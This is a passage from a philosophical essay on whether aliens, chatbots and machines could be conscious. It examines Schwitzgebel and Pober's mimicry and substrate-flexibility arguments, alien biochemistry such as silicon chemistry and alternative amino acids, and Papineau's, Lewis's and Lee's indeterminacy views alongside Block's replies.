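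They call the conclusion Default Liberalism, the view that, without specific grounds for doubt, we are justified in attributing consciousness to any behaviourally sophisticated entity. The extra step appeals to simplicity and symmetry. If some of these species are conscious and others aren't, that is unlikely to be a brute fact, and some striking difference should separate the two groups. If we can see no such difference in the alien, we should regard it as conscious, as we regard ourselves.

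Some discoveries would mean we could no longer assume by default that an alien species is conscious. We might find that the species had no flexible learning, or showed no sign of representing itself in complex ways. We might also open up an alien and find that it was empty or made of solid wood. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't give a complete list, but they suggest looking to influential theories of consciousness for the features that matter.

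This suggestion creates a problem, because some influential theories are about biology. Consciousness requires flexible learning according to one theory and metabolism according to Seth's, so if a lack of flexible learning is a ground for doubt, a lack of metabolism should be one too. Schwitzgebel and Pober want to remain neutral between theories. But if they let every theory cancel the default, it will hardly ever apply to an alien very different from us, and if they let only theories about function cancel it, they are no longer neutral.

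They also describe the expected difference in two ways. In the *Philosophers' Imprint* paper it is a "striking difference", which could be a difference in material. In the paper on substrate flexibility, Pober and Schwitzgebel say that the unconscious species should have some important functional deficit, meaning that they can't do something important. The second claim is much stronger, and a biological naturalist has no reason to accept it. She thinks the line between conscious and unconscious species falls between living and non-living things, or between species with something like neurons and species without. Those lines are simple too, and she doesn't consider them arbitrary.

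Schwitzgebel and Pober note that even Block, who rejects functionalism, expects consciousness to go along with something functionally important in creatures that evolved naturally. This gives their argument some support. But consciousness could do an important job in us while something unconscious does the same job in another species, leaving that species no less capable, just as electricity does in one of Block's two computers what fluid does in the other. Simplicity gives us a reason to doubt that consciousness varies at random among equally capable species. It is much less clear that simplicity gives us a reason to separate conscious from unconscious species by function rather than by biology.

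### Why copies are different

Schwitzgebel and Pober think that Default Liberalism doesn't cover many robots and chatbots, even if they behave in sophisticated ways, because they are mimics.

The account of mimicry is based on biology. Viceroy butterflies resemble monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and predators that avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic, and the predator is the receiver. The monarch's colours normally go with toxicity. The viceroy has similar colours because of how predators react to the resemblance, which explains the colours without supposing that the viceroy is toxic. It might be toxic to some predators, but we would need other evidence to show it.

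A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on has no intention to greet anyone, though people who say "hello" normally do. It makes the sound because its designers copied it from people, knowing how children would react. Schwitzgebel and Pober call something a consciousness mimic if it has outward features that suggest consciousness, and these are best explained as modelled on similar features of something else, for the sake of a receiver who takes those features as signs of consciousness in the original.

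Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models are consciousness mimics too. In the first stage of training, developers reward a model only for matching human text. If people had written different things, the model would give different answers, even if the world were the same. In later training, developers can also reward answers for being correct or achieving a goal, so the models are no longer pure mimics. But they think mimicry is still the main reason the output resembles ours. They say the argument would not apply to a system trained mostly by interacting directly with the world.

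Children also learn to talk by copying, but that doesn't make them mimics. When a child repeats a new word for an object, the best explanation is that she understands that the word refers to the object. She doesn't copy her crying from anyone, and it normally means that she is unhappy.

The mimicry argument shows that we can't infer that a mimic is conscious from signs that would normally suggest it, because the copying already explains them. The mimic could still be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore reject the principle that we should judge aliens and robots by the same tests. They accept that if an alien and a robot were the same in every way that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. But we don't know which ways matter, so it is reasonable to consider how each came to behave as it does. The doubt comes from the copying rather than from the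 robot's being artificial, so it would apply equally to an alien animal that had evolved to copy the signs of consciousness.

One difficulty is that we can also explain an alien's behaviour without mentioning consciousness. Natural selection would favour aliens that plan ahead and cooperate, whether or not they feel anything. If such an explanation is enough to make us doubt that the robot is conscious, it seems we should doubt that the alien is too.

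The paper offers a partial answer. Over evolutionary time, the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. The alien's behaviour is therefore good evidence that it really has abilities such as memory and planning, whereas a mimic needs only whatever satisfies its audience. But this is evidence only of the alien's abilities, and we still need the Copernican Principle to infer experience from them. A mimic might also acquire the same abilities if its audience was hard enough to satisfy, as Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge. The more demanding the audience, the less reason we have to treat the mimic differently from the alien.

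### If most sophisticated things are mimics

Mimics could also undermine the argument about aliens. Suppose that each of the 1,000 species builds nine kinds of behaviourally sophisticated mimic. Then 9,000 of the 10,000 kinds of behaviourally sophisticated entity are mimics. If we knew that no mimic was conscious, at most 10% of the kinds would be conscious. If each species built ninety-nine kinds of mimic, the share would be at most 1%, and we would be special among behaviourally sophisticated entities, just as we are among things that contain carbon.

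One of Schwitzgebel and Pober's three responses is that sophisticated mimics are probably rare. In nature, mimicry works best when the species being mimicked is plentiful. If viceroys outnumbered monarchs, predators would have less reason to avoid either. Aliens who sent robots across the galaxy would also want them to explore and make their own repairs, not to entertain an audience by seeming conscious. This is plausible for space probes, but the point about butterflies doesn't carry over well to manufactured things. People buy talking toys even though they know the toys are only copying them, so one species could go on making mimics until the mimics far outnumbered it. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that mimicry might be a passing stage in technology because machines with real understanding would be more useful, which may be right but is a guess about engineering.

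Another response is to remain agnostic about whether mimics are conscious. If we don't know that they are unconscious, we don't know that we are special. But if mimics are in the majority, this response awkwardly takes us from doubting that they are conscious to having a default reason to think that many of them are. Suppose that at least 20% of the 10,000 kinds have to be conscious for us not to be special. That is 2,000 kinds, and only 1,000 of them evolved naturally, so at least 1,000 kinds of mimic would have to be conscious.

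The third response, which seems the best, is to apply the principle only to sophisticated entities that aren't mimics. *Against Organic/Artificial Parity in Consciousness Attributions*, a set of slides by Schwitzgebel and Pober, similarly suggests that mimicry may be such an important difference that simplicity and symmetry no longer justify treating mimics like everything else. A biological naturalist might want to exclude everything without neurons too, but while we know why copying makes outward signs of consciousness less trustworthy, nobody has yet explained why a lack of neurons would.

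Even so, this response defends the principle better than it defends our belief that the alien from the spaceship is conscious. When the alien greets us, we don't know whether it evolved to communicate with its own kind or someone built it to copy a species that did. If nine out of ten such visitors were mimics, we would have to find out where this one came from before applying the default to it.

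## Alien chemistry and consciousness in other materials

Even if the Copernican argument works and many aliens are conscious, they might all be made of the same molecules as us. In their 2026 draft on substrate flexibility, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that they are probably not all made of the same molecules. They rely on three premises: the universe, over its whole history, contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species; these species have substantially different substrates; and some of the species with different substrates are conscious. If all three are true, consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

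The argument assumes that conscious beings are made of matter. It doesn't require that a chip could replace a neuron, or that a human brain could be copied in another material, because a conscious alien could have experiences very unlike ours.

### How different a substrate has to be

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a property completely substrate dependent if only one substrate can realize it, and completely substrate independent if any substrate can. Being an ordinary hydrogen atom is close to the first extreme. Being a cup is in between, since we can make cups from glass or ceramic but not from air. Consciousness must be in between too, or at least not completely substrate dependent, because a chimpanzee's brain is a slightly different substrate from ours and also supports consciousness. Granite presumably doesn't. The interesting question is how much the substrate can vary.

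They argue for substantial flexibility, and suggest that a conscious alien would establish this flexibility if its basic chemical building blocks were different from any found on Earth. These building blocks are mostly monomers, the small molecules that cells join into long chains, such as the amino acids in proteins. Two substances aren't similar enough just because they both contain carbon. Alcohol, caffeine and polyester all contain it, but they affect the body very differently.

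This standard is easier to meet than the word "substantial" suggests. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids. Some lineages have added a 21st, selenocysteine, and some microbes use a 22nd, pyrrolysine (Brown, Mayer-Bacon and Freeland, 2023, *Xeno Amino Acids*). Taken literally, Pober and Schwitzgebel's standard would count an alien as substantially different if it shared nineteen of our amino acids and had one that no organism here uses. That makes the second premise easier to defend but the conclusion less surprising.

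### Whether there are a thousand species

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a thousand species in about a trillion galaxies an extremely conservative estimate, because they take the median scientific estimate to be more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. (One per billion galaxies is 0.0000001% of one per galaxy. They give 0.000000001%, which is the right fraction with a percent sign wrongly added.)

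They cite Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, for the median. This is an odd source, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long evolution takes to reach intelligence and concluded that we may be the only intelligent civilisation in the observable universe.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, and that in roughly another billion the Sun will make the planet too hot for complex life. If the necessary steps usually happened quickly, we would expect intelligence to have appeared much earlier. But if steps such as the origin of life and of complex cells usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets would never complete them, and the rare ones that did would tend to finish late, as ours did. With three or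 four such steps, the model gives a 99% probability to rates so low that Earth had less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence.

This result assumes that aliens need steps like ours and that our existence is no evidence that intelligence is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their result reverses if we favour hypotheses with more observers. The same rule could rescue the 25-to-1 calculation about conscious species. Anyone who adopts it for that calculation also gains support for the first premise here, but has to accept the rule's strange consequences, such as near certainty that the universe is enormous or infinite.

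Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) combined published estimates in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and explained why a high average can be misleading. Suppose intelligence arises at a star only if nine things happen, and we guess a probability of 0.1 for each. The chance per star is then one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10^-44. Now suppose we think each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few very low values are enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

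When Sandberg and colleagues recombined the published estimates in this way, the median was 100 detectable civilisations in our galaxy, with a 30% probability of fewer than one and a 10% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. On these figures, the first premise is likely to be true. But the figures come from researchers' guesses, which Sandberg and colleagues think are overconfident. They estimate that our uncertainty about how often life begins covers some 200 orders of magnitude.

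Specialists' opinions don't improve the evidence much. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which 58.2% of astrobiologists thought intelligent life probably exists elsewhere, compared with 86.6% for basic life. One reader of Schwitzgebel's announcement, *New Paper in Draft*, complained that the paper mentions technosignatures (observable signs of alien technology, such as radio broadcasts) without stating that nobody has observed any. The complaint is fair, although such signals would be hard to detect if the nearest civilisation were in another galaxy.

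Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument could also work with simpler aliens. If vertebrates, octopuses and some insects are conscious, and an average galaxy has a million planets where animals of about that level eventually evolve, the observable universe would have 10^18 such planets over its lifetime. This estimate could hold even if language and technology are rare, but it may not hold if life or complex cells are. The first premise is therefore a reasonable guess, but not an extremely conservative one. If it is false and we are alone, consciousness might still be possible in other substrates, but there would be no alien species to compare with us, as the argument requires.

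### Other amino acids

The second premise depends on chemistry that laboratories can partly test. Biological molecules have a scaffold of atoms that can link into long chains. Other atoms, called heteroatoms, are attached to the scaffold and make the molecule chemically active. On Earth the scaffold is carbon, and the main heteroatoms are oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulfur. An alien could use the same elements in different monomers, a different heteroatom, or a different scaffold.

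The first kind of change looks the most likely. *What Would an Alien Amino Acid Alphabet Look Like and Why?* (Brown, Voráček and Freeland, 2023) uses a library of plausible amino acids that allows 10^54 possible sets. Our knowledge of protein folding might rule out all but one in ten million of these, which would still leave at least 10^45.

Despite these numbers, alien life might use the same set of amino acids as we do, because natural selection might lead to it repeatedly. Our 20 amino acids are unusually well spread in size, electric charge and how strongly they repel water, which affect how a protein folds and what it can do. *Peptides before and during the nucleotide world* reports the long-standing hypothesis that evolution on other Earth-like planets would therefore arrive at nearly the same set.

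There is some evidence against this. Ilardo, Meringer and colleagues (2015), in *Extraordinarily Adaptive Properties of the Genetically Encoded Amino Acids*, found a few alternative sets of amino acids that cover the range of useful properties even better than ours. Bioengineers have removed or replaced many of the standard amino acids and still obtained proteins. In *Xeno Amino Acids*, Brown and colleagues conclude that chemistry probably explains why life uses amino acids at all better than it explains which ones life uses. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes an invented set called Xeno-β, whose 20 members are unlike any in our genetic code but match our set's unusual mathematical properties. Its designers have been preparing to make proteins from such sets, which would be a much better test than a calculation.

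Even nearly identical sets of amino acids would not refute the second premise. It would be remarkable if life arose independently a thousand times and used exactly our set every time.

### Silicon

Changing a heteroatom would be more dramatic, and silicon is the most discussed candidate. No natural organism is known to bond silicon to anything except oxygen, but Frances Arnold's laboratory evolved a bacterial protein that joins silicon to carbon. Petkowski, Bains and Seager (2020), in *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life*, see this as a sign that life in water could use silicon as a rare heteroatom. They add that the experimenters supplied the silicon in a convenient artificial compound, and nobody has shown how an organism could extract it from rock.

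Sulfuric acid is a more promising solvent for silicon. It turns sugar to carbon in under a minute and would destroy our biochemistry, but many silicon compounds that fall apart in water remain stable in the concentrated acid, because the ions that attack silicon in water are not the main cause of breakdown there. Life in the acid could therefore use silicon as a common heteroatom, attached to molecular frameworks that were still mostly carbon. The clouds of Venus contain droplets of sulfuric acid at temperatures below 100 °C. Petkowski and colleagues call the biological uses they suggest for silicon in the acid "speculations, not predictions".

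Petkowski and colleagues conclude that life with nothing but silicon in its scaffold is "almost certainly impossible". Silicon bonds to oxygen far more strongly than to itself, and oxygen is plentiful in the universe, so silicon tends to end up in rock. Most chains of silicon atoms react with water almost at once. Even disilane, with just two silicon atoms, catches fire in air at 0 °C, while its carbon equivalent can be mixed with oxygen at 200 °C without igniting. Silicon compounds are much more stable in liquid nitrogen, but hardly anything dissolves in it, so there would be too few dissolved molecules for life.

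| Change from Earth's chemistry | How plausible it is | Main scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| One or more different amino acids | Very; evolution has already added two here | Carbon |
| Silicon as a rare heteroatom, in water | Possible, but costly in energy | Carbon |
| Silicon as a common heteroatom, in sulfuric acid | Chemically possible, otherwise speculative | Carbon |
| Silicon as the only scaffold | Almost certainly impossible | Silicon |

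This counts against the silicon alien of science fiction, such as the Horta in *Star Trek*, whose body has silicon where ours has carbon. The nearest realistic creature is carbon-based, probably lives in acid, and has silicon in some of its molecules. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this, and it doesn't undermine their argument, because any of the first three rows would count as a different substrate. But people sometimes mention silicon aliens to make conscious silicon computers seem less strange. The realistic alien doesn't help much with that, because its cells would be wet, full of carbon compounds and constantly reacting, much more like our cells than like a chip.

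Chemistry that supports life might still be unable to support a clever animal. Pober and Schwitzgebel consider two requirements for such an animal. It has to be large, with billions of specialized cells or something equivalent, which might exclude life without membranes that forms in droplets or porous minerals. It also needs some cells that coordinate the others and can change their responses as it learns. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our molecules could do this, especially if other molecules could also carry electrical signals. This seems right, but the argument rests on not seeing an obstacle, and they say that little has been written about the question.

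### Whether all the conscious species share our chemistry

Suppose the first two premises are true and at least 200 of the thousand species are conscious, as Pober and Schwitzgebel infer from the Copernican Principle. All 200 might still be made of the same kinds of molecules as us, while every chemically different species lacks consciousness. The third premise would then be false.

If consciousness had nothing to do with chemistry, this would be very unlikely. If just 50 of the thousand species differed from us chemically, the chance that none of them was among the 200 conscious ones would be about one in a hundred thousand. But someone who thinks our chemistry matters won't regard the match as a coincidence, so the calculation shouldn't persuade them.

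Pober and Schwitzgebel give two replies. The first relies on their claim that unconscious species should lack some important ability. They see no reason why every species with a different chemistry would lack one. A biological naturalist can still separate conscious from unconscious species by a biological difference rather than an ability, but she needs to say which difference. Having exactly our amino acids is one, but it's hard to think of a theory on which experience would depend on it.

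Their second reply applies the Copernican Principle to materials instead of species. Our substrate is the only one that supports sophisticated conscious life on Earth, but we know of no reason why it should be the only one that can do so anywhere. They call it "terrocentrism" to assume that it is.

I don't think the third premise needs either reply when the chemical differences are small. If an alien's nerve cells worked almost exactly as ours do, it would be odd if one unfamiliar amino acid, or mirror-image molecules, meant that it felt nothing. The premise depends much more on the replies for an animal with silicon-rich molecules in sulfuric acid, because we have no idea how similar its nervous system would be to ours. The argument is therefore strongest for aliens whose chemistry is close to ours, although it establishes less in those cases than it would for more alien chemistry.

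### A different chemistry can meet the same constraint

Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, uses flight to explain the difference between humanlike consciousness and consciousness in general. Perhaps only an eagle can fly exactly as an eagle does, but hummingbirds, bats and insects all fly in their own ways. The comparison is good, and it also shows that a property can exist in many materials and still have a strict physical requirement. Feathers, skin and insect wings are different materials, so flight is substrate flexible. But all of these animals fly by pushing against air, and none of them could fly in a vacuum. The argument leaves open whether consciousness has a similar requirement.

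An alien with an unfamiliar set of amino acids would presumably still take in energy, repair its tissues and produce its own parts. It might also send signals by moving ions across membranes. If so, it would meet a requirement for metabolism, for self-production or for the kind of signalling that interests Block. If it were conscious, that would refute only the claim that consciousness requires Earth's particular chemistry, a claim the leading biological naturalists don't make.

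Pober and Schwitzgebel nearly make this point themselves. In a note, they object that neither Godfrey-Smith nor Seth gives clear grounds for treating metabolism or self-production as a strict requirement, and they add that such abstract properties are probably highly substrate flexible anyway. That is plausible, but it means someone can accept their whole argument and still believe that only living things are conscious.

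Pober and Schwitzgebel try to extend the argument beyond chemistry. Systems with very different molecules would probably differ in their cells, in the layout of their brains and in how sensing, memory and emotion affect one another. Animals on Earth already vary in these ways, and conditions on other planets vary much more. They think it would be amazing if the cells that control behaviour were alike in every conscious species. They admit that this is speculative and that they know of no studies of how a brain would change if silicon were one of its main heteroatoms.

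If the argument is right, it counts somewhat against Block's suggestion about electrochemical signalling, because a thousand species could easily include some that signal in another way. It hardly counts against the view that life is required, because every species in the argument evolved, and astrobiologists count something as an alternative biochemistry only if it could keep an organism alive. Even if we knew that all thousand species were conscious, a functionalist would say that they all have the right organisation, a biological naturalist would say that they are all alive, and we could not tell from the list who was right.

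### Why the two authors disagree about chips

To tell those two views apart, we would need to know about something that behaves in a sophisticated way but isn't alive, such as a future computer. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about such a case.

Pober thinks we should assume that present computer chips can't support consciousness until we find a reason to think they can. We already assume this about most materials, and a proof that consciousness can exist in more than one substrate wouldn't show that it can exist in every substrate. Unlike biological naturalists such as Seth, Pober doesn't claim that consciousness needs metabolism or any other biological process.

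Schwitzgebel is more open to conscious chips. He thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require our own substrate, it is arbitrary to rule out any particular material that can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Anyone who rejects chips because of what they are made of should show either that chips can't support such behaviour or that silicon is inferior to carbon for some other reason. The failure of the neuron replacement argument shows neither, because a chip that is a poor substitute for a neuron could still be part of a very different conscious system.

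Neither position follows from the three premises. Pober's default is sensible for granite but awkward for someone who gives aliens the benefit of the doubt. If we need a reason to think a material can support consciousness, we might ask why an alien's unfamiliar molecules are exempt. He could answer that the alien's sophisticated behaviour provides the reason, but then a machine with equally sophisticated behaviour would seem to qualify too, unless it was a mimic.

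Schwitzgebel's challenge assumes that a line between living things and chips would be as arbitrary as a line between two sets of amino acids. A biological naturalist will say it is less arbitrary, because chemically different aliens would still metabolize and chips don't. She would still have to explain why metabolism matters to consciousness, but nothing about alien chemistry shows that it is irrelevant.

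## The view that there is no fact to find

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether chips could support consciousness, but both treat it as a question with a right answer. Most agnostics do too, but think we lack the evidence to find it. Some materialists suspect instead that when a being is different enough from us, there is no fact about whether it is conscious.

### Papineau on what our concept picks out

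Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, starts from materialism, the view that every conscious property is some material property, and argues that science will never identify which one. Suppose researchers find a physical property, P, that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. Anything with P also has a more abstract property, S, the pattern of causes and effects that P's chemistry carries out. Studying more humans can't show whether pain is P or S, as Prinz and Balog also argue.

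Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger" that has S but not P. Like Chalmers's Robot, it would say it was in pain whether or not it felt anything, so we couldn't find out by asking it.

Unlike Prinz and Balog, who conclude that we are ignorant, Papineau concludes that there is no fact for us to be ignorant of. In his view, even an all-knowing God couldn't say whether the doppelganger is in pain.

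He bases his argument on how our concept of pain gets its meaning, not on our inability to find the answer, which he agrees wouldn't show that there isn't one. Like Balog, he thinks that we pick out an experience by having it or imagining it. What such a concept refers to depends on what it tracks, and ours has tracked human experiences. Sorting those experiences by P gives exactly the same result as sorting them by S, so nothing about the concept ties it to one rather than the other.

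Papineau compares this with an Arctic people's word for whale oil. Someone introduces a petroleum product that looks the same and has the same uses. If the old word meant a substance with a certain chemistry or origin, it doesn't apply to the new product, but if it meant anything with that appearance and those uses, it does. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before the product arrived, so there may be no fact about which one they had meant. Papineau prefers this comparison to baldness because the difficulty is in deciding what kind of thing the word refers to, rather than where to draw a line along a scale.

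P and S are not the only candidates. The brain can be described at several levels between chemistry and computation, and each level may supply a property that fits human reports perfectly. Some philosophers also think that what we experience depends on our past contact with the things around us. If an exact physical copy of a person formed by chance in a swamp, it would have no such past but would give the same reports.

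The problem could also arise between biological brains. Papineau asks us to suppose that men's and women's brains carried out the same computation for pain using different arrangements of neurons. A woman could then trust other women's reports of pain, but she couldn't assume that men meant the same thing by the word, and no human could assume that an alien did.

### Whether consciousness itself can be vague

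One might object that the doppelganger must feel some way or other. Papineau agrees that it definitely feels however it feels, but he thinks it is vague whether its state is similar enough to human pain for our word "pain" to cover it. This is easy to accept about pain, since an alien might have a sensation that resembled pain in some respects but not others.

He says the same about being conscious at all, which is much harder to accept. If the doppelganger feels some definite way, it seems to follow that there is something it feels like to be the doppelganger, which is what we meant by calling it conscious. Sydney Shoemaker's view, as Block describes it, separates the question of whether a being is conscious from the question of which experiences it has. Being conscious is a matter of function, so a silicon being with our organisation would be conscious, but particular experiences depend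 partly on physical make-up, so it wouldn't share any of ours.

Papineau has to read "however it feels" so thinly that the phrase hardly refers to feeling. He speaks of the modes of being of cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones, and sees no reason why the phrase "like something to be" should divide them sharply. Only the doppelganger's material condition is then definite. A materialist can say that there is nothing else to be definite, but that offers little to anyone who hoped the doppelganger's inner life would turn out to be settled.

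Papineau can consistently call pain a material property even if nothing settles which one it is. He can say that the claim is true however we make the word "pain" precise. Similarly, a man with a little hair is either bald or not bald, even if nothing settles which.

A better objection is that a word's meaning may depend on more than the history of its use. Before chemistry, nobody had needed to distinguish water from another liquid with the same look and taste. Most philosophers think "water" referred to H2O even then, because nearly all the samples belonged to that one natural kind. If either P or S were a much more natural kind than its rivals, "pain" might refer to it in the same way. Papineau's view therefore requires that no candidate be much more natural than the others.

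There may be no fact about which physical properties consciousness requires. In his review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Ian Phillips asks why Block favours the biological level. The creatures we know to have experiences have brains, but they are also made of elementary particles and process information. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the data, which would favour psychology over biology. He also raises the possibility that consciousness is like being witty, which is real but isn't a scientific kind. If so, there may be no natural kind that "conscious" refers to in the way that "water" refers to H2O.

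Papineau gave a longer version of the argument in his 2002 book, *Thinking About Consciousness*. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) raises several problems for that version and concludes that it doesn't show our concepts are vague.

### Martians, madmen and animals

David Lewis reached a more limited kind of indeterminacy in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). He wanted a theory of pain that allowed for two strange cases. A Martian's pain consists of fluid inflating cavities in its body. A madman's pain is the same physical state as ours, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics.

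Lewis proposes that pain is whatever state plays the role of pain in the right population. Inflated cavities play that role among Martians, so the Martian is in pain. The madman's state plays it among humans, so he is in pain too, even though it doesn't play that role in him. This account gives a definite answer about whether an alien from an ordinary species is in pain, and the alien's chemistry doesn't affect that answer.

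The answer becomes indefinite when we can't say which population a being belongs to. Lewis preferred a natural group, such as a species, that includes the being and in which it is typical. He also gave some weight to including us, since the concept is ours. Most of these considerations usually agree. But there may be no right choice of population for a single creature built from human tissue and Martian plumbing, with states that play odd roles by the standards of both species. In that case, as Block says of Lewis's view, it is indeterminate whether the creature is conscious.

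Lewis's theory implies that a being could match you in every physical and functional respect, and be in the state you are in when you have a toothache, without being in pain, if it belonged to a population in which that state normally does something else. Block finds this consequence weird. Because of it, Pautz and Stoljar count Lewis as a forerunner of theories on which the character of an experience depends partly on things outside the head. Someone who thinks a toothache is simply how the tooth feels will find it hard to believe that it depends on other people's brains.

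Peter Carruthers makes a related claim about animals in his book *Human and Animal Minds* (2019). He accepts the global workspace theory of human consciousness. When a human brain broadcasts a perception, the perception reaches systems for speech, planning and reflection as well as for memory and action. A monkey's brain broadcasts to some similar systems, and an insect's perhaps to fewer. Carruthers thinks that we form the concept of consciousness from our own case, where all these systems are present, and that there is no fact about whether it applies to a creature with only some of them. He adds that this doesn't matter, because consciousness isn't a further property of the creature that we are failing to detect.

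Carruthers argues from animals whose brain cells are like ours but organised differently, and Papineau from a doppelganger organised like us but made of a different material. A real alien would probably differ from us in both ways. If either argument is sound, there is probably no fact about whether the alien is conscious, and if both are, it is hard to see how there could be one.

### Lee on how much the answer matters

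One can accept that the question about an alien has an answer and still doubt that the answer is important. Lee (2012) defends a view of this kind in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, but only if reductive materialism is true. He takes reductive materialism to mean that we could in principle define consciousness completely in non-mental terms, even if nobody could work out the definition by reflection.

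We tend to think that conscious beings differ from everything else more deeply than mammals differ from birds. Lee separates three things we might mean by this: that a description of the universe that omitted consciousness would leave out something major, that consciousness gives us a special way of knowing things, and that it gives a being a special moral status. His view, deflationary pluralism, is that consciousness may well be significant in such ways, but that it belongs to a family of similar properties that are about equally significant.

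Lee calls a property consciousness-like if its functional role is similar to the one consciousness has in humans. A being is quasi-conscious if it has a consciousness-like property that is just as significant as consciousness. Common sense implies that only conscious beings could be quasi-conscious, but Lee thinks some unconscious beings could be too.

Suppose that consciousness in us is a kind of synchronised firing, forty times a second, that brings together information from different parts of the brain. Suppose also that an alien has nothing like neurons and brings its information together in some other way. Then the alien isn't conscious. But it has something that does the same job by an equally interesting mechanism, and Lee sees no deep difference between it and us.

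The difference can also be much smaller. For example, lobsters might be only just conscious, and another community might use a word very like "conscious" that only just excludes them. Both communities would say that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if they feel conscious pain, but they would mean slightly different things by it and reach opposite conclusions about whether to boil them. The common-sense view is that the other community has overlooked something important about lobsters, but one kind of deflationary pluralist holds that its concept is as good as ours.

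Lee argues that a reductive materialist should judge a property's significance by starting with what it consists of, rather than with how important it seems to us. If consciousness is some complex arrangement of physical or functional properties, there will be many slightly different arrangements, and it would be surprising if exactly one of them marked the most important boundary in nature.

He compares his position to Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit thought that in some cases, such as stepping into a teletransporter, it is an empty question whether I would survive. The question may have an answer, but learning it would tell me nothing important about what was going to happen. Parfit refused to extend this view to consciousness. He imagined an extraterrestrial writhing after an injury, and found it incredible that there might be no real difference between its being in great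 pain and its being an insentient machine. Lee replies that no complex material property could make a difference as deep as the one Parfit had in mind.

Even if Lee is right, McClelland could also be right that nobody can tell whether certain systems are conscious, but our ignorance would not be about where a significant boundary lies.

Lee's reasoning is persuasive about how natural a property is, which is largely what his paper is about, but less persuasive about suffering. We didn't learn that pain is bad by studying its definition, so finding that the definition has close alternatives wouldn't obviously show that states fitting those alternatives are bad too. Lee points out that our ordinary reason for thinking an unfeeling copy of pain isn't bad is that it is nothing like real pain. That reason would be weaker if the alien's state turned out to be a good deal like pain, but we would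 still need to know which similarities matter.

### Block's reply

Papineau and Hartry Field raised the indeterminacy view as an objection while Block was working on his argument about Data. One version compares Data's case to that of an alien plant whose tissue resembles wood in some ways but not in others. We have to decide whether to call the tissue wood, because nothing remains to discover.

Block first objects to the idea that we would be deciding whether to extend the word "conscious" from our kind of physical make-up to another. This idea assumes the word now refers to something specific to our make-up. If consciousness is instead the broad organisation or the either/or property that Data shares with us, he is conscious whatever we decide.

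Block doesn't deny that consciousness can have borderline cases. A fish might be one, and so might Data. But we would need a reason to think Data is one, and our inability to find out whether he is conscious isn't such a reason.

Block then considers what happens when we make an indeterminate word precise. With whale oil, we can coin the term "oily stuff" and stipulate that it covers anything with the right appearance and use. The petroleum product is then oily stuff, and no question remains. Block tries the same with "consciousish". If we stipulate that being consciousish doesn't depend on any hidden scientific nature, we still need to know whether Data's sensation is the same as ours in that respect, and we have no more idea than before how to get evidence. If we stipulate that it does depend on our scientific nature, Data isn't consciousish, but we can still ask our original question of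 whether the state he is in feels the same as ours.

His other comparison is with heavy water, whose molecules contain deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The way people used the word "water" before they knew about heavy water may not settle whether it is a kind of water. We can use the word broadly and include it, or narrowly and exclude it, and once we choose, no further question remains. But if we choose to use "conscious" narrowly, so that it excludes Data, we can still ask whether what he has feels the same as what the word now refers to. Block adds that we could invent a word for consciousness that occurs on Tuesdays, and it would still make sense to ask whether it feels any different from consciousness that occurs on Thursdays.

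### What each side has to assume

Block is right that ignorance doesn't show indeterminacy, but Papineau agrees, and his argument rests on how the concept of consciousness gets its meaning. Block's point about the broad organisation doesn't answer that argument either. Consciousness can be the organisation we share with Data only if our concept refers to that organisation, and Papineau claims that nothing makes it do so.

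The argument about stipulated words is stronger, because it shows a real difference between pain and whale oil. Once we know what the new oil is made of and what it does, we have no further questions, but when we know the same about the alien, we still badly want to ask whether its state feels like ours. Papineau admits this and explains it as a leftover of dualism. When we think about pain by having or imagining it, a scientific description seems to leave the pain out, so we suppose that pain is something extra, which the alien must either have or lack. On his view, to keep asking about the alien is like knowing everything about the new oil and still asking whether it is *really* whale oil.

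This explains why we would keep asking even if there were nothing to find, but it doesn't show that there is nothing, since we would also keep asking if there were something. Block and Papineau disagree about whether the words "feels the same" in Block's question have a definite meaning when we apply them to a being unlike us. Papineau's view requires that they don't, while Block's requires that they do, which is part of what he means by calling consciousness real.

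Block's assumption seems more natural, but it creates a difficulty for a materialist, who has to explain what makes her concept refer to one material property rather than another when she has only ever applied it where both were present. A dualist doesn't have this difficulty, because he thinks the concept refers to something separate from both. Lee thinks it implausible that consciousness is an either/or property covering us and Data. Our words normally refer to unified kinds unless something in how we use them makes them refer to something else, and he finds nothing in our use of "conscious" that does.

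Papineau's assumption has the odd consequence that, if an alien formed a concept from its own states as we form ours, there might be no fact about whether that concept applied to us. A human with a toothache who is told this is unlikely to feel that her condition is now in doubt. Papineau can agree with her, because her own concept definitely applies to her. The alien could say the same about itself. So the view shouldn't lead us to imagine aliens in a state halfway between feeling and not feeling.

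### What would be left to investigate

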